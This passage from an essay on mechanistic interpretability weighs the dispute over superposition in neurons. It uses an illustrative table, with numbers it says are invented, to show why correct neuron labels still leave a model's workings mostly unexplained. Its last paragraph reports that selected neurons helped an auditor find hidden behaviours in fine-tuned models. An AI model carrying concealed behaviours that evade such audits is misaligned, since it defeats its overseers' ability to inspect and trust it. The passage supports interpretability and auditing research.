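According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's report, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, still thinks superposition is real.

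Potts is himself critical of sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, he posted a song mocking them and a rival family of methods. In his notes on the lyrics, *Methodological disaster zone*, he argues that even with perfect reconstruction and a fixed level of sparsity, different sets of autoencoder features can describe the same activations equally well. He also suggests that gated MLPs, the kind in Qwen3-32B, already resemble a sparse autoencoder and so reduce the need for a separate one, though he adds that this may be just his personal opinion.

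Potts had already accepted something close to Cammarata's practical conclusion, for different reasons. He cites Arora and colleagues, who found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. If that holds generally, studying neurons first makes sense whether or not the model uses superposition.

Cammarata can partly answer the complaint that the essay is only a hunch, because it offers experiments: the retrained image models, the car circuit and the layer cut to ten neurons. Goodfire's November paper has since added measurements of a language model. Given this evidence, "hunch" is too dismissive for the claim that neurons are readable, but it is still fair for the claim that language models don't use superposition, because the most direct experiments are on image models.

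Cammarata's answer to people who still believe in superposition is that its best-known example was a mistake and nobody has published another of the same kind. This is a good reason to doubt superposition in neurons, but it doesn't apply to the residual stream, where Linsefors expects superposition and the "utions" connection is a concrete example of its effects.

Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect neurons to be enough. In an interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and attention.

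### Why labelled neurons don't yet explain a model

Cammarata's 90% is an estimate of the share of neuron sides that have one main job, while Hilton's 0.01% refers to how much of a model's workings people understand. The two figures are compatible because a model could have a correct label on every neuron and still be mostly unexplained.

Suppose three neurons, each with a correct label, determine the model's answer to the prompt "The capital of the state where Boulder is located is". The table uses invented numbers to show how much each neuron raises or lowers the model's score for three possible answers.

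| Neuron | Denver | Boulder | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| State capitals | +2 | 0 | +3 |
| Avoid repeating a place in the prompt | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Denver is the top prediction, with a probability of about 71%, although no single neuron clearly promotes it above all other answers. The Colorado neuron promotes Boulder most, the state-capitals neuron promotes Austin most, and the third only rules something out.

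The labels are also a poor guide to what would happen if a neuron were missing. Without the Colorado neuron, the answer changes to Austin. Removing the state-capitals neuron lowers the probability of Denver only to about 67%, because Austin loses that neuron's support too. Both labels sound equally important, since the question asks for a capital, so a researcher needs the numbers and the competing answers as well as the labels to predict the difference. A full explanation would also have to cover how "Boulder" made the Colorado neuron fire.

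The "ACETYLCHOLINE" case shows that this happens in a real model. The tiny model's prediction is the sum of three paths, none of which ranks "E" first. The direct path from the last token favours "Mrs", attention favours "ely", and the MLP favours "ATION". "E" is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

Large models combine far more than three contributions. inneratom-ai found that the largest dense Qwen3 model in their study needs about 187,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Qwen3-32B also has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons in different layers, and in each pair the earlier neuron could in principle affect the later one. If 85% of those connections could be removed, as in the tiny model, about 200 billion would remain. Most of them won't matter for a particular answer, but the labels can't be used to tell which ones do.

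Contributions may not even combine as their labels suggest. Hewitt trained two steering vectors that each pushed a language model towards a different task. Their sum pushed it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt designed them to do this, but they show that a language model can respond to two vectors together in a way nobody would guess from its response to each one alone.

The hardest cases for safety are those that researchers haven't seen before. testingthewaters points out that one of the original aims of mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate problematic behaviour, including in future models. A description based on a neuron's past firings may be accurate on similar text but fail to predict what the neuron will do when neurons that rarely fire together do so in a new situation.

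Neurons can be useful even without a complete account of how a model works or an answer to whether it uses superposition. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, and used them without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.
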